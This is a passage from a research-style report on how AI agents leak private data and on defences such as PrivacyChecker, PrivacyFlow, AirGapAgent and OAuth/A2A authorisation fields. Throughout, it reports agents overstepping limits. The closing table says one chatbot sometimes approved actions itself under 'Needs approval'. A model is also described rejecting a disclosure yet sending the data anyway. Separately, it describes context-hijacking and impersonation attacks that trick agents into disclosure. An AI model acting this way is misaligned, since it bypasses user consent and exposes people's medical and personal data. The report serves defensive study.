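| Checker replaced by automatic blocking | 1.3% | 0% |

With automatic approval, the system leaked almost as much as without interception. The fixed rules ensure that a check takes place, but the checking model decides most cases. Automatic blocking reduced utility to zero, partly because the test was designed so that every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored all requests for consent.

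The harmless tasks required no sensitive information, so they do not show whether FlowSeal allows appropriate disclosures. In a separate test, a legitimate recipient needed sensitive records and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal completed the disclosure in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often (an average of 0.71 times per run, compared with 0.92 to 1.01). That explains only part of the gap, because FlowSeal also achieved fewer disclosures per consent request, about 0.46 compared with 0.64 to 0.90 for the other defences.

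FlowSeal would probably be too strict for the rota agent as well. Its checker must block any text derived from a protected record, so it should block "Not before one o'clock on Thursday" if the oncology appointment is such a record. The employee could approve the message, but then her assistant would have to ask her about an answer the norms already allow.

### Policies for a single task

A policy can be more precise if it covers only one task. *Contextual Agent Security: A Policy for Every Purpose* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model works only from the request and other trusted information, so a malicious email cannot influence the policy. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, which inputs are allowed and why. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy.

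Suppose the employee asks her assistant to tell the store which mornings she cannot work before 21 February. The policy might allow the assistant to read her calendar up to that date and send the rota agent one message without attachments. It would block the assistant from replying to all staff or sending a copy of the clinic's letter. If she asks the assistant a week later to send that letter to her insurer, a new policy would allow it, whereas a permanent rule against sending medical letters would block it.

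Such a policy is good at controlling recipients, attachments and tools, but much less good at controlling what a permitted message says. The assistant could still send "At the oncology clinic until one o'clock" to the right address. A language model also writes the policy, and it may misjudge what the task requires. Conseca's policies are meant to be readable so that people can check them, but few users will want to read one before every task.

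### Who decides what the label says

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write policy in a simpler setting. Its system controls which of an organisation's documents an assistant can retrieve. An accountable person or body writes the policy, and a program called the gate applies it before the assistant receives anything.

The gate checks whether the requester's role is on the document's access list and whether the requester is acting in the setting that matches the role. A doctor doing administrative work, for example, does not get a doctor's access. For documents about an individual, the requester must also have an assigned relationship with that person, so a nurse cannot open every patient's chart. The wording of the request has no effect, and the gate refuses anything the policy does not permit.

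The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 combinations of requester and document. With labels written by a person, the gate followed the policy in every case, permitting 259 and refusing 2,261. This confirms that the program works as specified. They then had language models write the labels. The table compares these labels with the human ones and counts the resulting errors.

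| Model writing the labels | Same sensitivity level | Same access list | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 |

The models were fairly good at judging how sensitive a document was and much less consistent at deciding who should receive it. Thornton and colleagues argue that a more capable model would not solve this, because a document's contents do not determine its access list. For example, a reader can't tell from a medical chart whether the clinic wants billing staff to read it.

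Errors in the models' labels caused the gate to block 10% to 39% of the requests it should have permitted, but to let through only 0.4% to 2.8% of those it should have refused. The rate of wrongly permitted requests looks low partly because 1,620 of the refusals were easy cases where someone from one part of the organisation requested a document from another.

Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. Such disagreements do not explain why each model's own labels varied between runs. When each model labeled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Taking a majority vote across the five runs did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, it led to 66 wrongly permitted requests, more than any of the five individual sets of labels.

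Thornton and colleagues also had models judge 214 flows from HIPAA court cases without the gate. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the court-based labels on 87.8% of the flows but permitted 11 of the 20 that the law prohibited. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of protection here, because a model that never prohibited anything could have scored up to 90.7%.

The researchers suggest that a model could draft the descriptive part of each label and a responsible person could approve the access list. That is practical for a clinic with a few types of document, but less practical for one person's mailbox.

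The gate also releases or withholds each document as a whole, so it could not give the rota agent the return date from the clinic's letter while withholding the diagnosis. And it controls only what an assistant receives. The employee may read her own letter, so the gate would deliver it to her assistant, which could then quote it to her manager.

### One label, two meanings

Within one organisation, a single authority can define what a label means, but the four agents in the return-to-work example have different owners, who may define the same label differently. Suppose the clinic marks the diagnosis "confidential", meaning that only people treating the employee and recipients she has approved may see it. At the insurer, "confidential" might mean that only parties to the insurance contract may see a document, and the supermarket is a party because it bought the policy. Even if the clinic's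 and the insurer's software each enforced its own definition perfectly, the diagnosis would still reach her manager.

One remedy is a sticky policy, which Lahjouji and Colaco describe as a set of usage constraints that travels with the data between organisations. The clinic could replace "confidential" with "only to assess this claim", which is clearer but still open to interpretation. DeYoung and colleagues found the same ambiguity in HIPAA, which lets a hospital give information to a public health authority to control a disease. They could not tell whether this purpose also limits what the authority may do with the information later.

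The stricter reading protects patients better but can interfere with their care. In an example from DeYoung and colleagues, a doctor sends blood samples to a laboratory but forgets to list billing as a permitted purpose. The laboratory cannot use the information to bill the patient, so it does not complete the analysis. Under the looser reading, "only to assess this claim" would explain why the clinic sent the diagnosis but would not restrict what the insurer did with it afterwards.

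## Having a model judge each disclosure

Neither the returning employee nor her clinic could write a policy in advance that would settle whether her assistant may mention the fish counter. A language model can decide such cases by inferring the norm from the situation: who is asking, what the task needs and what the recipient might conclude. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that agents need this kind of reasoning. Fixed filtering rules alone can't determine how much information is enough for a particular message, and neither can a list of secrets that the user writes beforehand. But a model may judge the same case differently from one run to the next, as Thornton and colleagues found when models labelled a clinic's documents.

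### Before the agent sees the data

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) is an early design that uses two language models. The first, called the minimiser, looks through the user's stored data and selects what the task needs. The second talks to outsiders and can access only that selection, so it cannot reveal the rest of the stored data.

The design defends against context hijacking, in which an outsider misrepresents the situation to make a disclosure seem appropriate. For example, the rota agent might claim that the store's first-aider needs to know about everyone's medication. *Air Gap* (2024), another version of the same paper, reports that a single such message reduced a Gemini Ultra agent's protection of user data from 94% to 45%. With the minimiser, protection was 97%, because the model that read the message did not have the data. A language model wrote the privacy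 labels, so the tests show that the separation works but not that the minimiser selects what real users would want.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related assistant for filling in forms that first writes an "information-flow card" listing the people involved, the type of data and the purpose. The assistant then decides field by field what to share.

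Staab and colleagues point out that AirGapAgent's minimiser decides only once per task which data is relevant, without considering what each recipient may know. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to tell both the store and the insurer about her return. The diagnosis is relevant because the insurer needs it, so the second model receives it and could send it to the rota agent. Vague requests are also a problem. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two open problems: working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, and restricting an agent's access before anyone knows what it will need.

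Many agents that operate apps send everything on the screen to a model on a company's server. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that filters the screen's contents on the user's device before they are sent. In the paper's example, a user wants help replying to an email while a notification on the same screen shows a verification code.

MINIM reads the screen as a structured list of buttons, text and input fields. A specialised model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the current task. A fixed rule then decides what the remote agent sees:

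- If necessity is below 1, MINIM removes the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity at least 5, it keeps the element but replaces the sensitive content with a placeholder.
- Otherwise it keeps the element unchanged.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 662 pairs of a task and a shopping, Reddit or Gmail page containing secrets they had invented. MINIM passed on about 12% of the elements, including 95% of those critical to the task. It exposed 10.1% of the unneeded sensitive content on the full screen, weighted by sensitivity and length. General language models that did the same scoring exposed 19% to 31%, mainly because they passed on more elements overall.

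Nearly all of MINIM's measured protection came from the necessity score. When Yu and colleagues left necessary but sensitive elements unmasked, leakage rose only from 10.10% to 10.14%, because their measure counts only content that the task does not need. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well masking protects sensitive content that the task does need. MINIM also does not account for web pages that try to manipulate the agent, or for what the company running the model could piece together over many screens.

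### Before a message leaves

A model can also check what an agent is about to send. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, first looked at why agents leak information that they recognise as private. The model they examined correctly classified information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but leaked some in 33.1% of cases when it had to act. Its instructions mentioned privacy, but its written reasoning rarely did. It typically noted that all the information was relevant and began drafting the email.

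Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, adds the missing step to the prompt. The model lists every information flow that the message would create, with a value for each of the five parameters. It then judges whether each flow is appropriate, answering "yes" or "no" with a short reason. Finally, it writes the message, leaving out the rejected items or making them more general. For the reply to the rota agent, it would list the return date, the four-hour limit and the diagnosis as separate flows with the same sender, recipient and subject. It should approve the date and the limit and reject the diagnosis.

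On the 493 PrivacyLens cases, PrivacyChecker cut the share of cases with a leak from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper describes a reduction of more than 75% across diverse models, but only DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that figure, and the reductions for the other seven models ranged from 39% to just under 75%. Helpfulness scores fell slightly, for example from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3 for GPT-4o.

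Making the model write down its judgements greatly reduced leakage in weaker models. Qwen3-14B's leakage rate was 15.9% when it stated its verdicts and 30.6% when it judged the flows without stating them. But models do not always follow their stated verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that, of the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked, it had wrongly approved the flow in 18 and had rejected the flow but included the information anyway in 11.

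In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) split extracting, checking and writing among separate models. The task was to summarise a meeting at which people discussed a secret about someone who joined later. A single GPT-4o model leaked the secret in 23.0% of runs and left out public information in 12.0%. With three models, leaks fell to 5.0% but omissions rose to 20.0%, although the abstract describes the method as preserving public content.

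In another version, the writing model saw only what the checker considered public, not the transcript. Omissions fell to 8.5%, but the secret still leaked in 15.0% of runs. The secret could hardly have reached the writer unless an earlier model had misjudged it as public, so dividing the work does not help much if that judgement is wrong.

### PrivacyChecker with live tools

In PrivacyLens-Live, agents fetch their own data. Wang and colleagues connected agents running OpenAI's o3 to working Gmail and Notion accounts through MCP. In a second version, the sender's and recipient's agents communicated through A2A. They also tried PrivacyChecker in three places. The table gives the share of the 150 cases that had a leak.

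| Where the check was | MCP only | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| No check, only an instruction to be discreet | 26.3% | 24.3% |
| In the agent's general instructions | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| In the description of the email tool | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| In a separate tool that reviews the draft | 5.3% | 8.7% |

The location made little difference, since the gap between 5.3% and 8.7% is about five cases. Without a check, o3 leaked in only 17.4% of cases in the original format. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher live rates to failed and repeated searches. In one case, an agent answering a proposal from another company found its owner's confidential strategic plan but missed the public presentation it could have sent.

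The check helped less in 36 additional cases with three tools, where the leakage rate fell from 28.6% to 16.7%, or from about ten cases to six. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain.

Gupta and colleagues independently tested PrivacyChecker on a sample of PiSAs scenarios, with GPT-5.6 Sol running the agents under a strict privacy instruction. PrivacyChecker filtered each agent's response before anyone else received it. Each table cell shows the rate without the check, then the rate with it.

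| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.8% → 6.2% | 97.0% → 77.9% |
| Coordinator | 16.1% → 13.2% | 58.9% → 51.4% |
| Peer to peer | 9.2% → 8.4% | 53.9% → 45.1% |

For the single agent, the check removed three-quarters of the violations and a fifth of the useful facts. Losing those facts does not seem to have affected the outcome, because the agent made the correct decision in 76.9% of runs with the check and 73.7% without it. The strict instruction also contributed. With the check but no privacy instruction, the violation rate was 16.1% and the agent gathered 92.8% of the needed facts.

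In the systems with several agents, the check only slightly reduced the number of inappropriate facts shared, and hardly reduced the number that reached the wrong user. These agents already shared much less than the single agent, so the check had less to remove, but each check still risked removing something useful. Privasis, a model trained to rewrite text without its private details, showed a similar pattern. For the single agent, it reduced violations to 5.9% and the needed facts to 74.6%.

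### Before the task begins

Checking each message separately can miss what a recipient will deduce from several of them. PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues published with PrivacyBench, therefore examines the agent's whole plan for a task before the agent acts. Suppose the employee writes, "Let work know what I need for the next few weeks." PrivacyFlow would go through five phases:

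1. **Triage.** It rates the sensitivity of each item and looks for information that would move from one setting to another. Here, medical information would move to an employer.
2. **Planning.** It breaks the message into the smallest useful items. For each, it records where the item came from, why someone collected it and who would receive it. It also notes what each recipient already knows, such as the manager's knowledge of the ten-week absence.
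3. **Simulation.** It works out what each recipient could infer. For example, a remark about strong smells could reveal her illness to her manager.
4. **Flow analysis.** It compares each item, and each possible inference, with the norms of the setting the information came from.
5. **Verdict.** It approves the plan, blocks it or consults the user. It can also send the plan back for revision, so that the message asks only for her to stay off the fish counter for now.

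When PrivacyFlow revises a plan, it first tries leaving an item out, then making it less precise, then masking it, and it asks for consent only as a last resort. Leaving an item out takes priority whenever a vaguer version would itself be revealing, such as telling the employee's manager that the employee "has some health considerations."

A separate copy of the model then carries out the approved plan. Unlike information-flow control, PrivacyFlow has no software to stop that copy from departing from the plan. This rarely mattered in the tests, where only 2 of 200 classified failures came purely from execution. Nine in ten came from triage and planning, and the most common error was choosing a more revealing detail than necessary, such as a street address when the recipient only had to confirm a postcode.

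The next table shows how PrivacyFlow performed on PrivacyBench. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, over the same model without a defence.

| Model | Sequences without a leak | Gain | Average utility, before → after | Steps on which it consulted the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.7% | 30 | 0.846 → 0.759 | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 37 | 0.922 → 0.766 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.1% | 22 | 0.970 → 0.942 | 3.1% |
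| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.8% | 55 | 0.902 → 0.716 | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 31 | 0.964 → 0.909 | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 58.8% | 46 | 0.892 → 0.780 | 73.2% |

These gains are far larger than those from a general instruction to protect privacy, which barely changed how often the models leaked. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that instruction prevented no leaks and reduced utility to 0.759, the same level as with PrivacyFlow.

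Lower utility matters if the user needs every errand done properly. The share of sequences fully completed without leaks fell from 26.8% to 19.2% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 46.1% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Much of the lost utility seems unnecessary for protecting privacy. Staab and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without PrivacyFlow on the same steps. PrivacyFlow caused 240 new task failures, but only 26 were on steps where it also prevented a leak. Most of the others were on steps where neither version leaked, and these usually failed because the plan left out a detail or named the wrong recipient. Better planning could therefore recover some utility without any loss of privacy.

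With the extra reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash took an average of about 26 minutes to complete a sequence of six errands, instead of 7, and used 2.9 times as many tokens. Staab and colleagues did not try to make the reasoning more efficient.

### What it costs to ask the user

An agent that is unsure can ask its owner, but every question takes up time the agent was supposed to save. With GPT-5.4, PrivacyFlow consulted the user on 5,253 of the 5,873 steps, or more than five times per sequence on average. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it did so about once in every five sequences.

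Staab and colleagues also rescored the results, counting a step as successful if the user had approved it. The share of GPT-5.4's sequences that had no leak and at least moderate utility then rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it rose only from 75.1% to 76.4%. The 98.2% is a poor measure of GPT-5.4's judgement, because the agent passed almost every decision to the user, whose approval counted as success.

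The user in these tests was another language model, which approved most plans with little objection. A real person might refuse more often or stop reading the questions. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* argues that people already click through consent notices routinely, which undermines data minimisation, and Meta's executives had the same worry about Muse. The number of questions is only a rough measure of the burden. Asking the employee once whether the personnel officer may know about her treatment is probably worthwhile, but asking her five times a week about her free hours is not.

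### Training a model to judge

Checks at run time add delay, so some researchers try to train the judgement into the model. Lan, Inan and colleagues did this in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, using about 700 synthetic examples. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. Their model gained reward for completing a task with appropriate information and lost reward for disclosing anything else.

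Microsoft reports PrivacyLens results for four small models, all now old. "Reasoning prompt" means the untrained model was instructed to work out which details the task required before answering. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leakage, original | Leakage, reasoning prompt | Leakage, trained | Helpfulness, original → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 → 1.84 |
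| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 → 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 → 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 → 1.18 |

Training reduced leakage by about a third in three of the models and barely affected how helpful they were. The reasoning prompt worked better than training only for Mistral 7B, and it cut that model's helpfulness to 1.17. Llama 3.1 8B did not improve with either method. It leaked least from the start, but it was also the least helpful, so it may have shared less of everything. Even after training, the other three leaked in about a third of cases, which is too often for an assistant with access to medical letters.

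Tamber and colleagues similarly used their PrivacyAlign annotations to train small models, with rewards from LLM judges that could see how people had assessed responses to the same task. Gupta and colleagues tested one of these models, which has 4 billion parameters, in PiSAs. As a single agent, it used or passed on 76.2% of the inappropriate facts and gathered 75.1% of the needed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special privacy training, used or passed on 24.8% of the inappropriate facts and gathered 97.0% of the needed ones.

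Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model's small size is probably the cause. Comparing it with much larger models does not show whether the privacy training helped. That would require testing the same small model before training. Its low violation rates in systems with several agents are not encouraging either, because in the peer-to-peer arrangement it shared only 5.7% of inappropriate facts but gathered just 16.5% of the needed ones.

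### How other training can undo it

Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples from their own line of work. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about privacy even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant and gave each one two equally useful replies. In one reply, the assistant asked before using information from emails, files or other sources, and in the other it used whatever it judged relevant without asking. They trained one version of each model on the cautious replies and another on the proactive ones, then tested both on PrivacyLens questions, which are unrelated to the office tasks.

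The proactive versions' accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models, and by 98.1% for GPT-4o mini. The cautious versions' accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. Since the requests were identical, the difference must come from how the replies treated information. The proactive replies were appropriate for a personal assistant, but the models apparently learned a broader habit of using any information they could access.

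Ordinary training data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Accuracy fell by 20% to 24% after training on conversations about emotional situations and by 17% to 19% after training on customer support. Training on school mathematics problems made almost no difference. The models trained on conversations and customer support still scored about as well as before on tests of harmful requests and general knowledge, so a company that ran only those tests would not notice the drop in accuracy.

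All the models in the study are now old, and the PrivacyLens accuracy measures which answer a model chose, not what it sent to anyone. But PrivacyChecker also depends on a model choosing the right answer. If the supermarket fine-tuned its rota agent on friendly conversations with staff and then had the same model check its messages, the training might have weakened the check as well as the agent. A separate model without this training would be a safer checker. Either way, the supermarket should repeat its privacy tests after each round of fine-tuning.

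### What the judge takes on trust

A model that judges a disclosure has to identify the recipient and the transmission principle, and it often learns both from the other side's message. Suppose the employee's assistant receives a request that reads, "This is the claims agent. I need the diagnosis to calculate your payments." The insurer is allowed to have the diagnosis for that purpose, so a good checker should approve the reply. But if the supermarket's rota agent sent the request, the checker has applied the right norm to the wrong recipient. A more capable model might notice an odd detail in the request, but it can't detect the deception from the text if the wording is exactly what the insurer would use.

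Requesters can also be honest about who they are and still ask for more than they should receive. In 31% of the PrivacyFlow failures that Staab and colleagues classified, the model either underestimated how sensitive the information was or overestimated what someone had agreed to. In one, the model treated a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula. In another, it took a reference to "the medical information he's requesting" as consent to tell an insurer about a pregnancy and a genetic mutation.

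Most tests of these defences do not measure how often false claims would succeed. The users in PiSAs all cooperate, and Yu and colleagues assume that the remote agent may be curious but follows the rules. In PrivacyLens-Live, each agent has a description of its owner and the people its owner knows, which the researchers extracted from the test cases and checked by hand. Real agents may have no reliable description of the person or company writing to them.

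AirGapAgent offers partial protection because its minimiser chooses the data before the outsider can argue for more. But the minimiser bases its choice on the task, so if the task is to send the insurer what it needs for the claim, the selected data will include the diagnosis. An impostor can then get the diagnosis by convincing the second model that they are the insurer.

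## What agents tell each other about permission and purpose

If the supermarket's rota agent poses as the insurer, a cryptographic credential can expose it, because the rota agent does not have the insurer's key. The standards that connect agents handle such identity checks well, but a recipient learns much less from them about whom the information concerns, why the other side wants it and what may happen to it afterwards.

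### A delegated request, step by step

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, which A2A also supports. OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. Once the account holder signs in and approves the access, the program receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. The token has one or more scopes, which are labels for what it permits, such as "files:read". Authorisation is optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

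Suppose the insurer's claims agent needs the returning employee's diagnosis from the clinic's records agent. Over A2A, the request could go like this:

1. **Identity.** The claims agent downloads the records agent's Agent Card, which names the clinic and lists the credentials it accepts. A digital signature on the card can show that the clinic published it. The clinic also has to identify the insurer. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity software for agents, describes a signed badge that shows which organisation published an agent.
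2. **Access token.** The employee signs in with the clinic and approves the insurer's access. The clinic's authorisation server issues a token to the claims agent.
3. **Scope.** The token has a scope that the clinic has defined, such as "records:read".
4. **Call.** The claims agent sends its request with the token. The records agent checks that the token is genuine, current and sufficient, and returns the diagnosis.
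5. **Onward call.** If the records agent has to fetch the diagnosis from a hospital's MCP server, it needs a second token. An MCP server must reject any token that was not meant for it. The records agent can trade its first token for a suitable one through a procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define.

The second token can name both the employee and the agent now acting for her. It can also list the agents that acted earlier, but under a draft from the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, these entries are only informational. The hospital therefore has no standard way to verify the whole chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar lack of consistency when agents act for people across organisations.

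*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for recording the chain of agents in a token. Depending on the format, the token discloses all of the agents, some of them or only the latest. The choice affects privacy because a token that listed every agent could let a travel service at the end of the chain learn that an oncology clinic's agent was at the start.

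An agent may also discover halfway through a task that it lacks permission for the next step. In A2A, it can pause the task and ask for authorisation. If the requester is another agent, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request to its own requester, and so on up the chain until it reaches a person. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the chain could read a credential sent through it.

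A2A does not define what such an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY notes that an agent must not assume the approval covers later messages, even in the same task. The credential's issuer or the organisations have to settle these questions, or someone has to write an extension to A2A.

### What the standard fields contain

The next table compares the fields in these standards with the details needed to judge an information flow. The A2A column is based on the field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

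| Detail | MCP authorisation | A2A message | OAuth token or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The client program's ID | Only whether the requesting or the answering side wrote it | The account holder and the agent now acting |
| Recipient | The server the token is for | None in the message; the Agent Card gives an address and can name the organisation | The service the token is for |
| Data subject | None | None | None |
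| Information type | Scopes, such as reading files | Only the file format | Scopes, or finer types that both sides have agreed on |
| Purpose | None | None | None in the core standards |
| Retention | None | None | None; the expiry date applies to the token |
| Limits on onward sharing | None for data; servers may not pass on other services' tokens | None | None for data |

Some fields have misleading names. A2A's "role" field records only which side of the exchange wrote a message. Applying contextual integrity requires knowing the capacity in which someone acts, such as treating a patient or assessing a claim. The "sub" field in OAuth tokens is short for "subject", but it normally identifies the account holder rather than the person the information is about. If the employee's assistant opens a letter about her sister's health, "sub" still refers to the employee.

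A2A's "context" is an identifier that groups messages, and it is also unrelated to a social context. Agents may use it to keep a history for later tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets each agent choose when to delete that history and recommends that it document its policy. The insurer therefore decides how long to keep what the clinic sent.

Developers can add the missing details themselves. They can give an MCP tool an input for stating a purpose, and A2A messages can carry free-form metadata. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) introduced a format for including detailed permissions in OAuth requests. Each permission has a type, which determines what it may contain. But as Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, the standard provides no way to publish a description of a type, so the two sides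 have to agree on its meaning separately.

Health care already has such an agreement. A security profile from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, has a required field for the purpose of use when one organisation's software requests access from another's. A supermarket would have no reason to add support for it to its rota agent.

A2A also has no standard field for the action a caller wants. An Agent Card lists an agent's skills, but the caller has no standard way to specify one in a message, so the recipient has to infer the request from ordinary text. The clinic's software could not apply a rule such as "insurers may request a diagnosis but not therapy notes" without interpreting each message. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the skill, action and resources it wants. The declaration could narrow the caller's existing permissions but not expand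 them, since otherwise a caller could gain access by claiming it. No such extension has been registered.

### A valid token with an inappropriate reply

Suppose the rota agent asks the claims agent to confirm the employee's return date. It presents a token with the scope "claims:read", which the insurer issued to the supermarket as the policyholder. The token is genuine, current and intended for the insurer, so it passes every check. The claims agent replies, "Lymphoma claim: return confirmed for 11 January."

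The clinic's token has no effect on this reply, because the claims agent already has the diagnosis on file. A narrower scope, such as "return-date:read", would help only if software also checked the reply against it. OAuth checks whether a caller may make a request but doesn't detect anything a language model has added to the answer.

To prevent the disclosure, the diagnosis would have to reach the insurer with conditions attached, and the insurer's software would have to keep them in the claim file. They might look like this:

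| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The employee |
| Information type | Diagnosis |
| Sender | The clinic, as her healthcare provider |
| Recipient | The insurer, as assessor of her claim |
| Purpose | Only to assess this claim |
| Onward sharing | Not without her consent |
| Retention | Until the claim and any legal retention period end |
| Consent | A reference to the consent she gave in November |

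The insurer's software could then remove the diagnosis from the claims agent's reply and let the return date through.

The clinic could put these fields in the metadata that A2A allows on a task's results. It could also define them as an extension and mark the extension as required on its Agent Card. Its agent would then have to return an error to any client that did not declare support for it. This would exclude software that cannot read the conditions, but not an insurer that declares support and then ignores the conditions.

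Requests also need a purpose field to show whether a question about the employee's hours is for the rota or for a promotion decision. A dishonest manager could still enter "scheduling" for both, but the field would leave a record of the lie.

### Conditions that travel with the data

Standard fields for purpose and retention date back to at least 2002, when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, completed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). P3P let a website describe in machine-readable form what data it collected, why, who would receive it and how long the site would keep it. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 read a short version of these policies and blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable one.

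Many sites published whatever policy would get their cookies accepted. In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined the short policies of 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Google's policy began with "This is not a P3P policy!", and Internet Explorer accepted it because the browser ignored words it did not recognise. P3P had no way to ensure that these policies were accurate, and W3C declared it obsolete in 2018.

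The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, expresses what a recipient may, must and must not do with data or other content. Its rules can depend on a purpose, a recipient or a date. News organisations use a version of it to specify rights to photographs and articles, and European data-sharing projects use it for offers and agreements between companies.

ODRL defines how to structure such rules, and the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) provides terms to use in them, covering purposes, kinds of personal data and legal grounds. A W3C community group maintains DPV, and its users are mainly researchers and developers of compliance tools. If the clinic and the insurer both used DPV's terms, they would be less likely to mean different things by "confidential". But neither ODRL nor DPV makes anyone comply with the rules, which takes software at the recipient's end or a contract.

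Under IEEE 7012, a recent standard from the engineering association IEEE, the individual proposes the terms. Their software offers an organisation one of several standard agreements, and both sides keep a record if the organisation accepts. An assistant could do this for its owner without her having to read anything. The standard is too new to have been widely used, and a large company that can refuse an individual's terms has little reason to accept them. The organisation's duty to follow the terms comes from the agreement, and how binding the agreement is depends on the law.

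Sticky policies, which travel with the data, can have stronger technical protection. In a design that researchers at Hewlett-Packard developed in the 2000s, the exchange would work roughly as follows:

1. The clinic encrypts the diagnosis and binds its conditions to the encrypted file, so that any change to them is detectable.
2. The insurer receives the file but cannot read it.
3. The insurer asks a trusted third party for the key, proves its identity and accepts the conditions.
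4. The third party records the request and releases the key.

The insurer must obey the conditions up to this point because it cannot read the file otherwise. But once its claims agent has read the word "lymphoma", it can write the word in a new message that has no conditions attached, so the insurer would still need label checking inside its own system. Full sticky policies remain mostly a research topic, although many companies use related software that stops staff from forwarding or printing protected documents.

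A consent receipt is a record of what someone agreed to. The Kantara Initiative, an industry association for digital identity, published a format for these receipts, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC later published a specification for consent records. A typical record lists who asked for the data, what kinds of data they wanted and for what purposes, and when the person agreed. Few consumer services give people these receipts.

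A receipt for the employee's November consent would help the clinic check what she had approved and help her challenge any other use. It would not stop a recipient from misusing the data. It can also become out of date, so the clinic would need to check that she had not since withdrawn her consent.

Signed mandates in payment systems have more force. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with support from more than 60 organisations. In its original design, one mandate records what an agent may buy and within what limits, and another records the exact items and price the user approved. A digital signature reveals any later change. Ghumare describes payment authorisation as a layer that runs beside A2A, not inside it.

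A shop has a strong reason to respect a mandate because it wants to be paid, and the payment company can refuse a purchase that does not match the mandate or reverse it later. There is no similar check on a disclosure. The insurer can use the diagnosis as soon as it arrives, without further approval, and nobody can undo what the supermarket's manager has learned.

Mandates can themselves disclose too much. If the employee's assistant describes the purchase as "a soft hat to wear during chemotherapy", everyone who reads that mandate learns about her treatment. "A soft hat for under £40" would be enough.

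### What products ask users to approve

These mechanisms can transmit an owner's wishes only if the owner has a way to express them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They then tried each available setting, revoked the access and checked whether it had ended.

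| Product | What the user could set | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself |
| Claude Cowork | Approval of access to files | Old sessions kept their access, and the app offered no way to revoke it |
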